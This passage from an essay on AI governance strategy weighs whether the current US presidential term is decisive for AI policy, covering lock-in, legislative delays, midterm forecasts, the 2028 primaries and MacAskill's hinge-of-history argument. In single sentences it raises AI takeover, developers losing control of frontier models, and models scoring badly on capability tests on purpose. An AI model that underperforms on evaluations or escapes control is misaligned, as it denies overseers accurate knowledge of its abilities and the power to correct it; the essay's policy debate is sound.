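| Ending ageing | Probably far above human level | Time for medical research |

The first step needs little more than a willing government. McGuire points out in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the US government can buy Americans' phone locations, financial transactions and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently there was too much of this data to analyse, but AI can now do it cheaply. McGuire also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, as saying that AI had cut some of the work of identifying targets in the Iran campaign from hours or days to seconds. Working that fast presumably leaves fewer people in a position to object.

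But a government can't replace its soldiers overnight. Congress would have to pay for the machines, engineers would have to build them, and serving officers would have to deploy them. All these people could still refuse, but the more of them a government replaced, the less it would matter if the rest refused.

This makes some decisions look much more pivotal than others. Contracts and technical standards that officials write in the next few years could determine whether a military AI obeys the president personally or refuses unlawful orders. Requiring companies to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons may save many lives, but it does little to stop a ruler from staying in office. The argument about rulers therefore supports only some AI safety laws, though people often cite lock-in as a reason to pass them in general. Laws that make AI systems less likely to take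 control themselves may be urgent for a separate reason, since an AI takeover could also be permanent.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued on the blog Cold Takes that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that case. His post *Weak point in "most important century"* describes his earlier treatment of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it mainly covers whether lock-in would be feasible rather than how likely it is. It allows that almost nobody might want to build an institution that they could not later change themselves.

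MacAskill thinks lock-in is fairly likely this century, mainly because people in power usually try to keep it. History supports that premise. But wanting to keep power for another term is very different from keeping it for a million years, and neither work argues that the critical moment will come before 2029. Still, lock-in doesn't have to last that long to matter for AI policy. A government that used AI to stay in power for fifty years would be a catastrophe for the people living under it, and fifty years is much easier to achieve than a million.

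### Early rules and later opponents

Some early rules have lasted a long time without help from AI. Forethought points out that the American Founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has preserved them, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the US were first to build superintelligence and set up AI institutions on the same principles, the Founders' influence might last far longer. But the US Constitution is one of the most successful in history, so it is weak evidence of how long an ordinary AI law would last.

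The evidence is clearer that companies are organised to resist rules. In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists. The companies would employ many of them anyway to lobby on copyright, privacy and electricity, but all of them can also work against an AI bill. In the 2026 elections, however, groups that favour faster AI development spent less than their opponents. Both sides are becoming better organised, and it isn't obvious which will gain more by 2029.

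Dependence may be a bigger problem than lobbying. A government can threaten to shut down a company only if it can manage without the company's products. If AI systems come to run command and control for American weapons, a regulator who wants to withdraw a system will have to explain what replaces it. A regulator would face the same problem with a company whose AI did a large share of the country's work.

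Legislation is also slow. Even a popular bill takes Congress at least six to nine months. The responsible agency then needs several months to hire staff and several more to write detailed rules, and companies get more time to comply. On this optimistic timeline, a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support could have taken effect 29 months later, by October 2027. A bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in June 2029, five months into the next presidential term. So a law the new Congress passes might not bind anyone until the present period is over, and the next administration would help decide what it means in practice. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, executive orders and agreements with companies may be the only measures that could take effect in time.

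### Three reasons for waiting

Some people who worry about AI would still prefer a few more years of research before campaigning seriously. They give three main reasons, and advocates of acting now answer each one.

The first objection is that nobody knows which policies would help. Advocates answer that some policies are very likely to be worthwhile, such as making a developer consult an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. They estimate that even a strict set of rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its revenue in 2025. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that an audit would have a 0.1% chance, or any chance, of preventing those deaths. The same arithmetic could justify almost any cheap policy that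 someone believed might help.

Another reason to wait is that advocates aren't yet good enough at politics, and a clumsy campaign could strengthen the opposition. Supporters of acting now reply that advocates will learn only by practising, and that any serious bill will attract opponents whenever it appears. That is probably true, but opponents learn from practice too, as Leicht observed after the fight over SB 1047.

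Finally, there are too few experienced people to run a large campaign. The proposed answer is to pay recruiters, train newcomers and offer contracts long enough to attract professionals with mortgages. This seems right, but building an effective mass movement might take three years, longer than Trump has left in office.

The strategic case for urgency developed in January 2025, when Trump had just returned to the White House and both Altman and Amodei had said they expected AGI within about three years. Some people working on AI safety concluded that many existing plans were obsolete. They recommended putting much less weight on projects that would take several years and more on communicating with the public and with conservatives. They argued that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could be enough to make that scenario the top priority.

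Two years later, that advice has a mixed record. Conservatives such as Hawley and Bannon became important allies, and Anthropic kept its most capable model from the public, much as the strategists had predicted companies would. But the strategists had also put the chance of a Democratic Senate at only 20% and advised against appealing to the left in the near term. They did warn against alienating Democrats, and anyone who ignored that warning would now have few allies in the Democratic majority that controls both chambers.

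### The argument from neglect

Another argument for acting now holds even if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon. If it does arrive soon, only the people already working on it can prepare for it. If it arrives later, many more people will have joined them. So each person should do more good by preparing for an early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made the general case using formal models. He assumed that nobody knows when a risk will arrive, that each extra unit of work achieves less than the one before, and that more people will work on the problem in future. He concluded that society may be underinvesting in work on scenarios where AI comes soon, even though they are relatively unlikely, because people in the future will not be able to go back and do that work.

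A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2029, after 1,000 people have worked on its risks, and an 80% chance that it arrives about ten years later, after 10,000 have. Suppose also that the benefit of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already working. The value of an extra person is then

0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002 for the early arrival, and

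0.8 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00008 for the late one.

Preparing for the early arrival has 2.5 times the expected value of preparing for the later one, although the early arrival is only a quarter as likely. It would still be the better choice if the probability of early arrival were anywhere above about 9%.

But people who wait can also become more effective. In this example, someone who could multiply their resources by more than 2.5 in those ten years, or just under 10% growth a year, should save them for the late arrival. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, fast enough to make waiting the better choice here. The example is too simple to settle the matter, but it shows that neglect alone doesn't justify acting now. The case for acting now depends on whether a person's resources grow faster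 than the field becomes crowded. A trained researcher may gain little by waiting, while a student or a donor may gain a lot.

*Timelines to what?* considers whether someone should take a master's degree before working on AI risk. The degree would make them more useful after 2028, but by then everyone else would be more useful too. The post recommends starting work now, even with less training, and compares this to arriving at a fire right away with a weaker hose.

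Delaney also argues for preparing for an early arrival in *What timelines to act on*, because it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round. If AI turns out to be slow, Delaney reasons, there will be time to make new plans. According to a comment on *Broad timelines*, most work aimed at an early arrival will probably still be useful if AI comes late.

The rule that urgent work comes first and everything else can wait is only partly true, because some of the most valuable long-term projects have to start early. Delaney gives the example of building a community, which nobody can do in a rush at the end. Forethought adds outreach to students, help for researchers who want to build up AI safety work in China, and support for junior politicians who may later reach senior office. A state legislator first elected in 2028 could be a senator by 2040, but one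 who first runs in 2038 probably couldn't.

### Haste and repeated alarms

If early rules last, their mistakes will too. The Centre for Future Generations wants immediate action on AI, yet it warns that the EU's AI Act may have come too soon. The Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It doesn't cover several of the dangers that most worry the Centre, including military uses and the concentration of power. The EU may have committed itself to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops.

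Careful drafting can reduce this danger. Many proposals identify the most advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them, and a threshold that makes sense in 2027 may be useless by 2030. A law can let an agency revise the threshold, or it can expire unless Congress renews it. But making a law easier to correct also makes it easier to weaken, so advocates who want to protect good rules from the next government have to accept some risk of protecting bad ones. Waiting for the technology to settle may not help much, because if progress keeps accelerating, legislators in 2030 will find AI even harder to keep up with.

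Another objection is that people have said "now or never" about AI before. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt wanted more preparation for the early arrival of transformative AI, which did not arrive in the following decade. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations said the window for shaping AI was narrowing rapidly. In September 2026 journalists reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms, and two months later the elections created a new opportunity.

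Some of these cases aren't failures. Cotton-Barratt had called an early arrival relatively unlikely, and the journalists were writing only about the period before the elections. Repeated warnings can also be justified even if most of them turn out wrong. If every presidential term had a 20% chance of being the decisive one, somebody who raised the alarm each time would be wrong in four terms out of five on average, but it would still be wise to prepare. However, listeners can't easily tell this person from an alarmist, and they may stop listening before the warning comes true.

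McGuire thinks AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, and that the near-absence of federal regulation can't last through the coming backlash over jobs, surveillance and security. In this account, time is running out to design good policy before a crisis forces politicians to act. That is a good reason to draft bills now. But if McGuire is right, major AI laws are coming whatever happens before 2029, and the next president and Congress may write them.

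## The case that the decisive politics is still to come

Some people who take AI risk seriously expect governments to make the important choices later in the decade, when the dangers are easier to see and different people hold office. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has developed this view furthest. Leicht first set it out in a post-mortem on the years after ChatGPT's release and has revised it since, partly because some of the political changes Leicht was waiting for have happened.

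### What went wrong the first time

In December 2024, Leicht judged that the window ChatGPT opened had been too small, partly because the drawbacks of safety rules would have come long before any benefits. It is hard to win support for such rules from voters who are already tired of bureaucracy and would see no noticeable improvement in their lives in the meantime.

Policy organisations usually hedged the written versions of the warnings that damaged advocates' credibility, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and politicians remembered the worst scenario.

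Alliances also caused problems for safety advocates. In Europe, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but saving the Act put them in a coalition with other demands that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, so critics could portray the bill as an attempt by threatened workers to slow AI down. When advocates agreed with the leading AI companies about testing, other critics accused them of regulatory capture.

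Leicht thought the government institutes that test AI models were the great success of the period, because they had made few enemies, had built up expertise and would have credibility when the next window opened. Events have mostly supported this. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but kept the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute also survived a change of government and has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, according to *Radical Optionality*. But the institutes may have lasted because they can't force a company to do anything. An institute that could block a release would probably face the same opposition as a law.

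Leicht's forecast that the opponents of SB 1047 would be more effective next time has held up less well. California passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both mostly require transparency. According to a summary in the comments on Herd's post about the 2028 primaries, SB 53 makes developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, with penalties of at most $1 million per violation. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* describes $200 million in political funds ready for use against safety advocates. That money didn't stop either law, though the threat of a fight may have helped keep them modest.

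In the 2024 essay, Leicht also conceded that advocates should have pushed even harder if they believed the first window was their only chance. So whether they acted too early depends on whether there will be another chance in time.

### New governments and new questions

After Trump's re-election, many AI policy organisations rewrote their proposals in the language of American supremacy and beating China. They reasoned that transformative AI might arrive during this presidency, so no other government would matter. Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025) called this short-sighted, because Democrats would remember which organisations had flattered Republicans once they regained power. It argued that Republicans might well lose the midterms and then the presidency, since the administration was unpopular and American voters tend to turn against whoever governs.

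Leicht also argued that even if advanced AI arrived by 2028, governments would still have to decide how to spread its benefits, what to do about jobs and how to handle the new balance of power. Only a few scenarios, such as very rapid self-improvement by AI, would leave them nothing to decide, and Leicht thought these too unlikely to justify betting everything on one party.

The midterm forecast was right. The claim about self-improvement is more doubtful now that so many employees of AI companies want ways to control its pace. Politics could also continue long after the most important decision had been made, just as a country can argue about welfare for decades after one group has gained control of its army.

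Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* puts the decisive period between the wide deployment of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence. Before then, politicians won't care enough to consider drastic proposals, and nobody will know enough about the technology to write good ones. Unfortunately, the systems that finally get politicians' attention could also make it harder for them to decide well:

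- Mass layoffs of office workers could lead to a crackdown on AI or to welfare promises that governments can't keep.
- Countries without access to the best systems might attack a rival before it gets too far ahead.
- Legislators would hear so many alarms at once that they couldn't tell which ones mattered.

Leicht therefore recommends working on employment policy, international access to AI and governments' technical understanding, and leaving detailed rules for superintelligence until later. This is good advice if the period lasts for years, as Leicht expects, but a six-month period would end before Congress could pass even a popular bill.

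The case for leaving the details until later rests on how often AI has changed faster than regulators could adapt. The drafters of the AI Act first concentrated on particular uses of AI, then added a threshold based on training computation when powerful general-purpose models appeared. Companies later found that models did better if they could think for longer while answering, and a training threshold doesn't measure that extra computation. In *A Moving Target* (2025), Leicht admits to having no strong answer on what ideal AI regulation would contain, but still supports transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which make sense for almost any kind of AI.

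### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

By 2026 the next window was close enough for Leicht to make more specific forecasts in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* and in a ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress would deadlock on AI until the midterms | January 2026 | By mid-September eleven bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor |
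| Little other AI policy would happen before then | January 2026 | Trump signed the June order on testing models before release |
| With thin majorities, a few defectors could block a law | January 2026 | Democrats won 260 House seats |
| The midterms might be fairly quiet on AI | August 2026 | AI groups spent $72.3 million, and voters decided 41 measures on data centres |
| Both parties would feel they had to act in 2027 | August 2026 | Too early to tell |

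Leicht has been better at predicting Congress than at predicting the White House, where one new model changed the agenda within weeks. The last forecast has some early support. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

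Leicht had meanwhile become more worried about public attention. *Seductive Salience* (2026) argues that once voters care a lot about AI, policy will follow the general mood about prices and jobs more than anything AI does. Strong public feeling is effective at blocking proposals, such as the ban on state AI laws, but bad at producing precise rules. Leicht would like experts, companies and legislators to reach a compromise on frontier safety before most voters take an interest, and admits that this is uncomfortable in a democracy.

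This largely supports the case for acting now. If the politics of 2028 will be loud and careless, good rules have to come earlier, and the window Leicht wants to use opens in January 2027, while Trump is still president. Leicht and the people who call the present decisive therefore agree about when to act, though they may disagree about how much to ask for.

### Could Republicans be good stewards?

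Dean Ball, who later became the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that the 2024 election was an opportunity because Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take catastrophic risks seriously. In his view, the Democratic Party is a coalition of groups that each want something, so its AI policies tried to deal with every social problem at once. His example is a federal standards agency's voluntary guide to AI risk, which suggests that developers and companies using AI consult environmental groups, trade associations and many others about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. Ball thought Republicans could instead hire good technical people and let them study a few severe risks, though he stressed that he was not predicting they would.

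For more than a year the administration mostly ignored the possibility. McGuire notes that even its national framework of March 2026 focused on overriding state rules. But after Mythos, the administration did roughly what Ball had described. The June order covered powerful models and security but left out bias and the environment. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI published a plan for federal oversight and a bipartisan draft bill was under discussion.

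So Ball was largely right about what a Republican safety policy would look like, but it took a scare to produce one, and the policy was voluntary. The administration has also used its powers erratically. *Radical Optionality* says that in its dispute with Anthropic, the administration appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

### The fear of locking in the wrong rules

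Ball also worries that early rules would be hard to change later, which could make their mistakes permanent. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he nonetheless put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

Suppose that in 2027 Congress sets up a licensing agency to stop AI from escaping human control. Only a few companies can afford the process, so developers stop releasing open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Ten years later it turns out that AI is fairly easy to control, and the real danger is a company worth $50 trillion that can dictate to governments. Open models might have spread that power around, but hardly any exist, so nobody campaigns on their behalf to repeal the licensing law. The licensed companies defend the agency because it keeps competitors out, and its staff are experts in controlling AI rather than in limiting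 corporate power.

This is a serious challenge to people who want strict rules because they fear a permanent concentration of power, since those rules might help cause one. Nuclear energy is a possible precedent. *Radical Optionality* suggests that heavy regulation kept nuclear power from being cheap, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result.

But some early rules for technology have failed by becoming irrelevant. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs would soon have been out of date, leaving the law too weak. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Having no rules also creates path dependence, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

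Ball supports some regulation. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, after new "reasoning" models impressed him. His fear is a strong argument against licensing systems and bans, but a weak one against making companies report what they know.

### The 2028 primaries

Herd thinks the choice of the next president may matter most. Herd argues that careful forecasts put much of the probability of transformative AI in the 2029–2033 presidential term, and that a president could slow development without waiting for Congress. Since voters dislike AI, both nominees will probably sound cautious about it by the general election. The primaries are therefore the best chance to pick someone who means it, and in 2028 neither party will have a sitting president running.

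A commenter replied that voters don't care enough about AI for it to decide a nomination. In a poll the commenter cited, about a third of voters named the economy as their most important issue, 7% named immigration and 4% named foreign policy, but AI didn't appear. When asked which party they agreed with on AI, 51% didn't care or saw no difference, compared with around 20% on issues like immigration and abortion.

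*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* gives a reason to think this could last. In tests in several countries, political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation changed people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to engage in political action. Messages about catastrophic risk might work differently, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that talking about AI will mobilise voters.

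Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, disagrees. In *2028: The AI election*, he calls AI the number-one issue of the next presidential race and cites a poll in which 65% of voters said it would be important to their choices in 2026. He also reports that by early October, one in five advertisements from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centres. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, also expects an "AI election", with the parties competing over how to handle the upheaval. The polls don't contradict each other, because a voter can call AI important and still care more about the economy. An election about jobs and electricity bills could easily produce a president with no interest in whether AI might escape human control.

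Herd accepted that high salience was only a possibility, but noted that voters' concerns are scattered, so a fairly small shift could make AI as salient as immigration. That would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire. If party leaders effectively choose the nominee, advocates can try to persuade the leaders instead. Another commenter observed that prediction markets gave at least an 80% chance that the next president would come from a group of 10 to 20 well-known politicians. Educating those politicians seems more promising than searching for an ideal candidate, and it could work even if AI never decides anyone's vote.

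The primaries take place in early 2028, however, and Herd wants advocates to find or persuade candidates by the end of 2027. The next president may make the decisive choices after January 2029, but much of the work to influence those choices would have to happen under the current president.

### Building capacity first

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes acting on some things now and waiting on others. Governments should quickly build the ability to regulate advanced AI, and hold back from heavy rules until they know which ones they need. Its proposals include the following:

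- Developers would report safety results and security measures to the government. Under a rule proposed during Biden's presidency, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.
- Employees could warn the government of serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law.
- Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, and agencies could call on a reserve of outside experts in an emergency.
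- An agency would define "frontier model" and update the definition as the technology changed.
- Congress would override state laws only once it had decided on a federal approach.

The last proposal shows that keeping options open can mean opposing deregulation. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably not repeal a broad ban on state AI laws or soon pass substantial federal rules to fill the gap.

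The plan is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that with so much at stake, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth the money. But they would not expand the president's emergency powers, which a government could use to entrench itself.

Ball and Leicht could support much of this list, and so could many people who want stricter rules later. But when the danger arrives, a government might have excellent experts and detailed reports and still have no legal power to stop a release. A reader of Bullock's (2026) shorter version of the argument noted that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

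One solution is for Congress to pass a conditional rule now that takes effect only when models reach a certain level of ability. Winter and Bullock like this idea, but Leicht doubts it would work. Tests of ability aren't reliable enough, developers could make their models score badly on purpose, and politicians get little credit for a law that may do nothing for years.

Expertise can also disappear when governments change. Another of Bullock's readers argued that the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, makes it much harder to build an expert staff. An agency with flexible powers could stop being useful when a new president takes office.

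### Waiting for a warning

Waiting makes sense only if the danger gives some warning. Leicht conceded in 2024 that the argument for a later push is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps. In February 2025, Leicht wrote that public support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident, but that AI might never have an accident of that kind. Leicht warned that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly", and the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

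An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a rule passed today would prevent 30% of the expected harm. A better rule, written after a clear warning, would prevent 60%, but only if it took effect in time. If the chance of a timely warning is *p*, waiting is better when

0.6 × *p* > 0.3,

so *p* must be above 50%. On the optimistic timetable in the previous section, a federal law takes 29 months to go from introduction to taking effect, so the warning would have to come at least that long before the disaster. Building capacity in advance could shorten the delay and make waiting safer.

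So far there have been warnings but no catastrophe. The White House reacted to Mythos within weeks. By September 2026, high-profile cyber incidents had led legislators from both parties to propose AI policies, amid concern that developers might lose control of frontier models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). These responses support Herd's view that politicians who ignore forecasts will still respond to events.

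But the response was only a voluntary order and some bills that stalled in Congress. The warning from Mythos also depended on Anthropic choosing to announce the model and hold it back. Releasing a similarly capable model to the public without notice would probably have been legal, according to *Radical Optionality*.

People can also misread a warning. Leicht expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause, and told ChinaTalk that companies already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. Lawmakers could use up a policy window responding to a scare about jobs, without making dangerous models any safer.

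If warnings are valuable, preventing small accidents might be a mistake. When a commenter suggested making companies liable for harm their algorithms cause, Herd worried that this would prevent minor disasters that might alarm the public. The commenter compared this reasoning to driving without a seat belt so that small crashes teach you to be careful. Herd answered that it depends on whether today's safety methods will work on more capable systems. If they will, preventing accidents is simply good, but if they won't, small accidents may persuade people to slow down.

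Governments can avoid most of this dilemma by requiring companies to report near misses, which would provide much of the information without the injuries. California's SB 53 already requires reports of critical incidents. A reporting law has to be in force before an incident happens, so even people who want to wait for a warning have a reason to pass one now.

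## The case that later decades may matter more

The arguments so far mostly depend on the important choices about AI coming within about ten years. A third view is that this may be wrong, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. People in many periods have thought that their own time would decide the future, but at most one of those periods can have been the most decisive. Philosophers have therefore asked how much evidence is needed to conclude that the present is special.

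### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought science was giving people the power to transform or destroy themselves, and that humanity would be safer if it survived the next few centuries and could spread to other planets.

MacAskill narrowed the hinge of history claim to one that bears on what people should do with their money and time. In his version, we are among the very most influential people (for example, the top million) out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending resources at a given time instead of investing them, where investing includes recruiting more altruists as well as buying shares.

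If the present is not unusually decisive, altruists have a strong reason to invest their money and spend it later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the money's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold over the same period. Spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are good enough to make up for the lost growth.

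Some people think the present is unusually decisive. According to the "time of perils" view, humanity has acquired weapons that could destroy it but will later become wise enough, or spread out enough, to be safe. Others expect someone to lock in their values soon, most likely through superintelligence. If either view is right, the present is extremely influential, provided that people alive now can affect the outcome.

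### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's base-rate argument starts from the rule that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of the population. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being among the 100 funniest at 100 in 5.4 million.

If humanity settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with as many people as Earth, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever live would then have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would still be only one in a hundred million.

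Evidence can sometimes overcome odds like these. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet people who see the cards laid out rightly believe that they came out in that order. But if the pack came out in perfect order, they would suspect that nobody had shuffled it. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in the same way, because it much more likely seems true because people reason badly about the importance of their own time. Current events are vivid, and anyone who wants more action on extinction risk has a motive to believe that the risk is high.

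His historical example is Li Si, an adviser who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer China's feudal lords, telling him, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." The Qin dynasty fell about 15 years after unifying China. But emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years, so Li Si was at least partly right about the moment's importance.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* gives figures that show how a claim can remain improbable despite strong evidence if its starting probability is very low. Suppose that exactly one of 100,000 centuries is the most influential, and that the people living in it would see convincing signs of its importance. Suppose also that people in 1% of the other centuries would see equally convincing signs, perhaps because of a new religion, a world war or an industrial revolution. There would then be about 1,000 false alarms, so someone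 who sees such signs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living in the most influential century.

The evidence in this example is very strong, since it makes the claim about 100 times as likely as before. A medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance would make its hypothesis at most about three times as likely. In 2019, MacAskill put his credence in the hinge claim between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made up. He also thought even 0.1% might justify spending a lot on this century's risks, because so much would be at stake.

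### Replies to the base-rate argument

This argument depends mostly on the figure of 100,000 centuries. Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected in a comment on the 2019 essay that the starting probability should fall over time. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord also counted time in human lives instead of years, which makes the coming century about a twentieth of human history so far. His method gives a starting probability of 2.5% or 5%. Evidence as strong as in the example above would raise the 5% figure to 84%.

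MacAskill replied that the same method gives silly answers to other questions. The first person would have to put a 50% chance on being the strongest person in history, even knowing that billions of people would follow. Ord answered that he would use the method only where the size of the future population is unknown or where an early event can prevent later ones. That restriction seems reasonable and fits extinction well, but it fits influence less well because people can't use an opportunity they don't understand, and they may not understand it until late.

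Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill evaluates a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit worried that humanity might not survive, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes the assumption that it will survive for a very long time. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would have no need to prevent extinction this century.

The obvious repair is to allow for uncertainty about how many people there will be. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions. The starting probability of being among the million most influential is then the average value of 1/*N*, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average value of *N*. Mogensen supposes that humanity has a 10% chance of ending with the 7.7 billion people now alive. If it does end with them, a person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being in the top million, so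 the overall probability is at least

0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000.

Mogensen's correction makes the probability more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion, but it is still low. Evidence as strong as in the example would raise it only to about 1 in 770, so the claim would remain unlikely.

Other critics of MacAskill think most of the coincidence lies in living so early in history, rather than in living in the most influential century. If humanity has a vast future, everyone alive today is among the first 100 billion or so of trillions upon trillions of people. Between a twentieth and a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, so living in the most influential century would be only ten or twenty times as surprising as living this early. There are also ordinary reasons to expect early people to have unusual influence, such as the fact that they all live on one planet, where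 a single disaster could kill everyone. Someone who still finds the coincidence too great should perhaps conclude that the future will be short, or that we are living in a simulation of an early period.

The base-rate argument also counts against the advice to save. If people today can turn $1 into $17,000 for their successors, they have far better opportunities to do good than almost anyone who will ever live, and MacAskill considers that kind of privileged position improbable.

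MacAskill has since moved towards the hinge claim. A section of a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, is headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He now thinks decisions in the next few years could affect the world for millions of years.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument against the hinge claim is that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so later people should have more influence than we do. This argument doesn't depend on a starting probability.

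An educated European in 1600 who tried to improve the distant future could easily have made it worse, and MacAskill would prefer that they had passed their money on to us. Educated Europeans at the time believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and they approved of slavery and of torturing heretics. MacAskill would also prefer that people in 1970 had passed their money on, though he is less confident about this. The idea that nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" dates only from the 1980s, and philosophers began serious work on the ethics of future populations only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* came out in 1984.

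People today also lack a good estimate of how likely civilisation would be to recover from a catastrophe that killed most people, and a satisfactory theory of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should save forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits leaves a slightly shorter future to improve.

Mogensen finds the argument puzzling because causes come before their effects. People in 1600 shaped everyone who came after them, so it is hard to see how we could have more influence than they did. We could only if much of their influence counts as investment, which MacAskill's definition excludes. But the definition doesn't make clear what counts as investment. Recruiting altruists does, while changing a society's values through its religious institutions apparently doesn't. Many cases in AI policy are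 similarly unclear. A grant to train congressional staff might improve a bill in 2027, which looks like spending, or produce a well-informed senator in 2045, which looks like investment.

A long rise in the value of direct spending also doesn't show that a donor should wait. Suppose that direct spending did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, and that investing the same resources has always done exactly as much good as spending them. The value of spending has risen steeply, but donors have no reason to save, because the two options are still equally good. To decide whether to wait, a donor needs to know which option is better now.

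This weakens the argument considerably, but the point about knowledge still applies over shorter periods. Researchers have published in-depth analyses of some of the most worrying AI risks, such as AI-assisted coups, only in the last few years. A donor who spent everything on AI governance in 2015 could not have funded work on a danger that hardly anyone had described.

### From all of history to a few decades

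The base-rate argument is much weaker for AI governance, where the choice is between periods of a few years. Trump's term has about two years left, and the next thirty years contain fifteen periods of that length. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the present one has a prior probability of about 7%. Evidence that multiplied the odds by only ten would raise this to 42%. It would therefore not be an extraordinary coincidence if a particular presidential term were the most important in thirty years.

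MacAskill considers a middle case, in which we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. He finds it more plausible than the full claim but still doubtful, because the features that make our time unusual, such as fast economic growth, would apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. Similarly, AI's rapid improvement is a reason to think that the 2020s and 2030s matter more than the 1990s, but it doesn't show that 2028 matters more than 2033. Showing that would require evidence about when dangerous systems will arrive and who will be in office.

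It also matters whether people can pass their resources on to a later period. Money and published research are easy to pass on, and so, to some extent, are trained people. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and hundreds of people now work in it. Political opportunities can't be passed on. Nobody can save a Senate majority for 2040, and a legislator who declines to vote for a bill in 2027 doesn't get an extra vote later.

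Even money grows much less in a few decades than in two centuries. This is what one unit saved at the end of 2026 would become at different rates of growth:

| Growth per year | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 69 |

The first row shows the growth an ordinary investor might hope for. The other rows show the range of growth in the effective altruism community, which gained people and donors as well as investment returns. That growth may not continue, and savings can disappear. According to Forethought, donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism by 2021, but $16.5 billion of it came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. A movement's members can also lose interest in its original goals.

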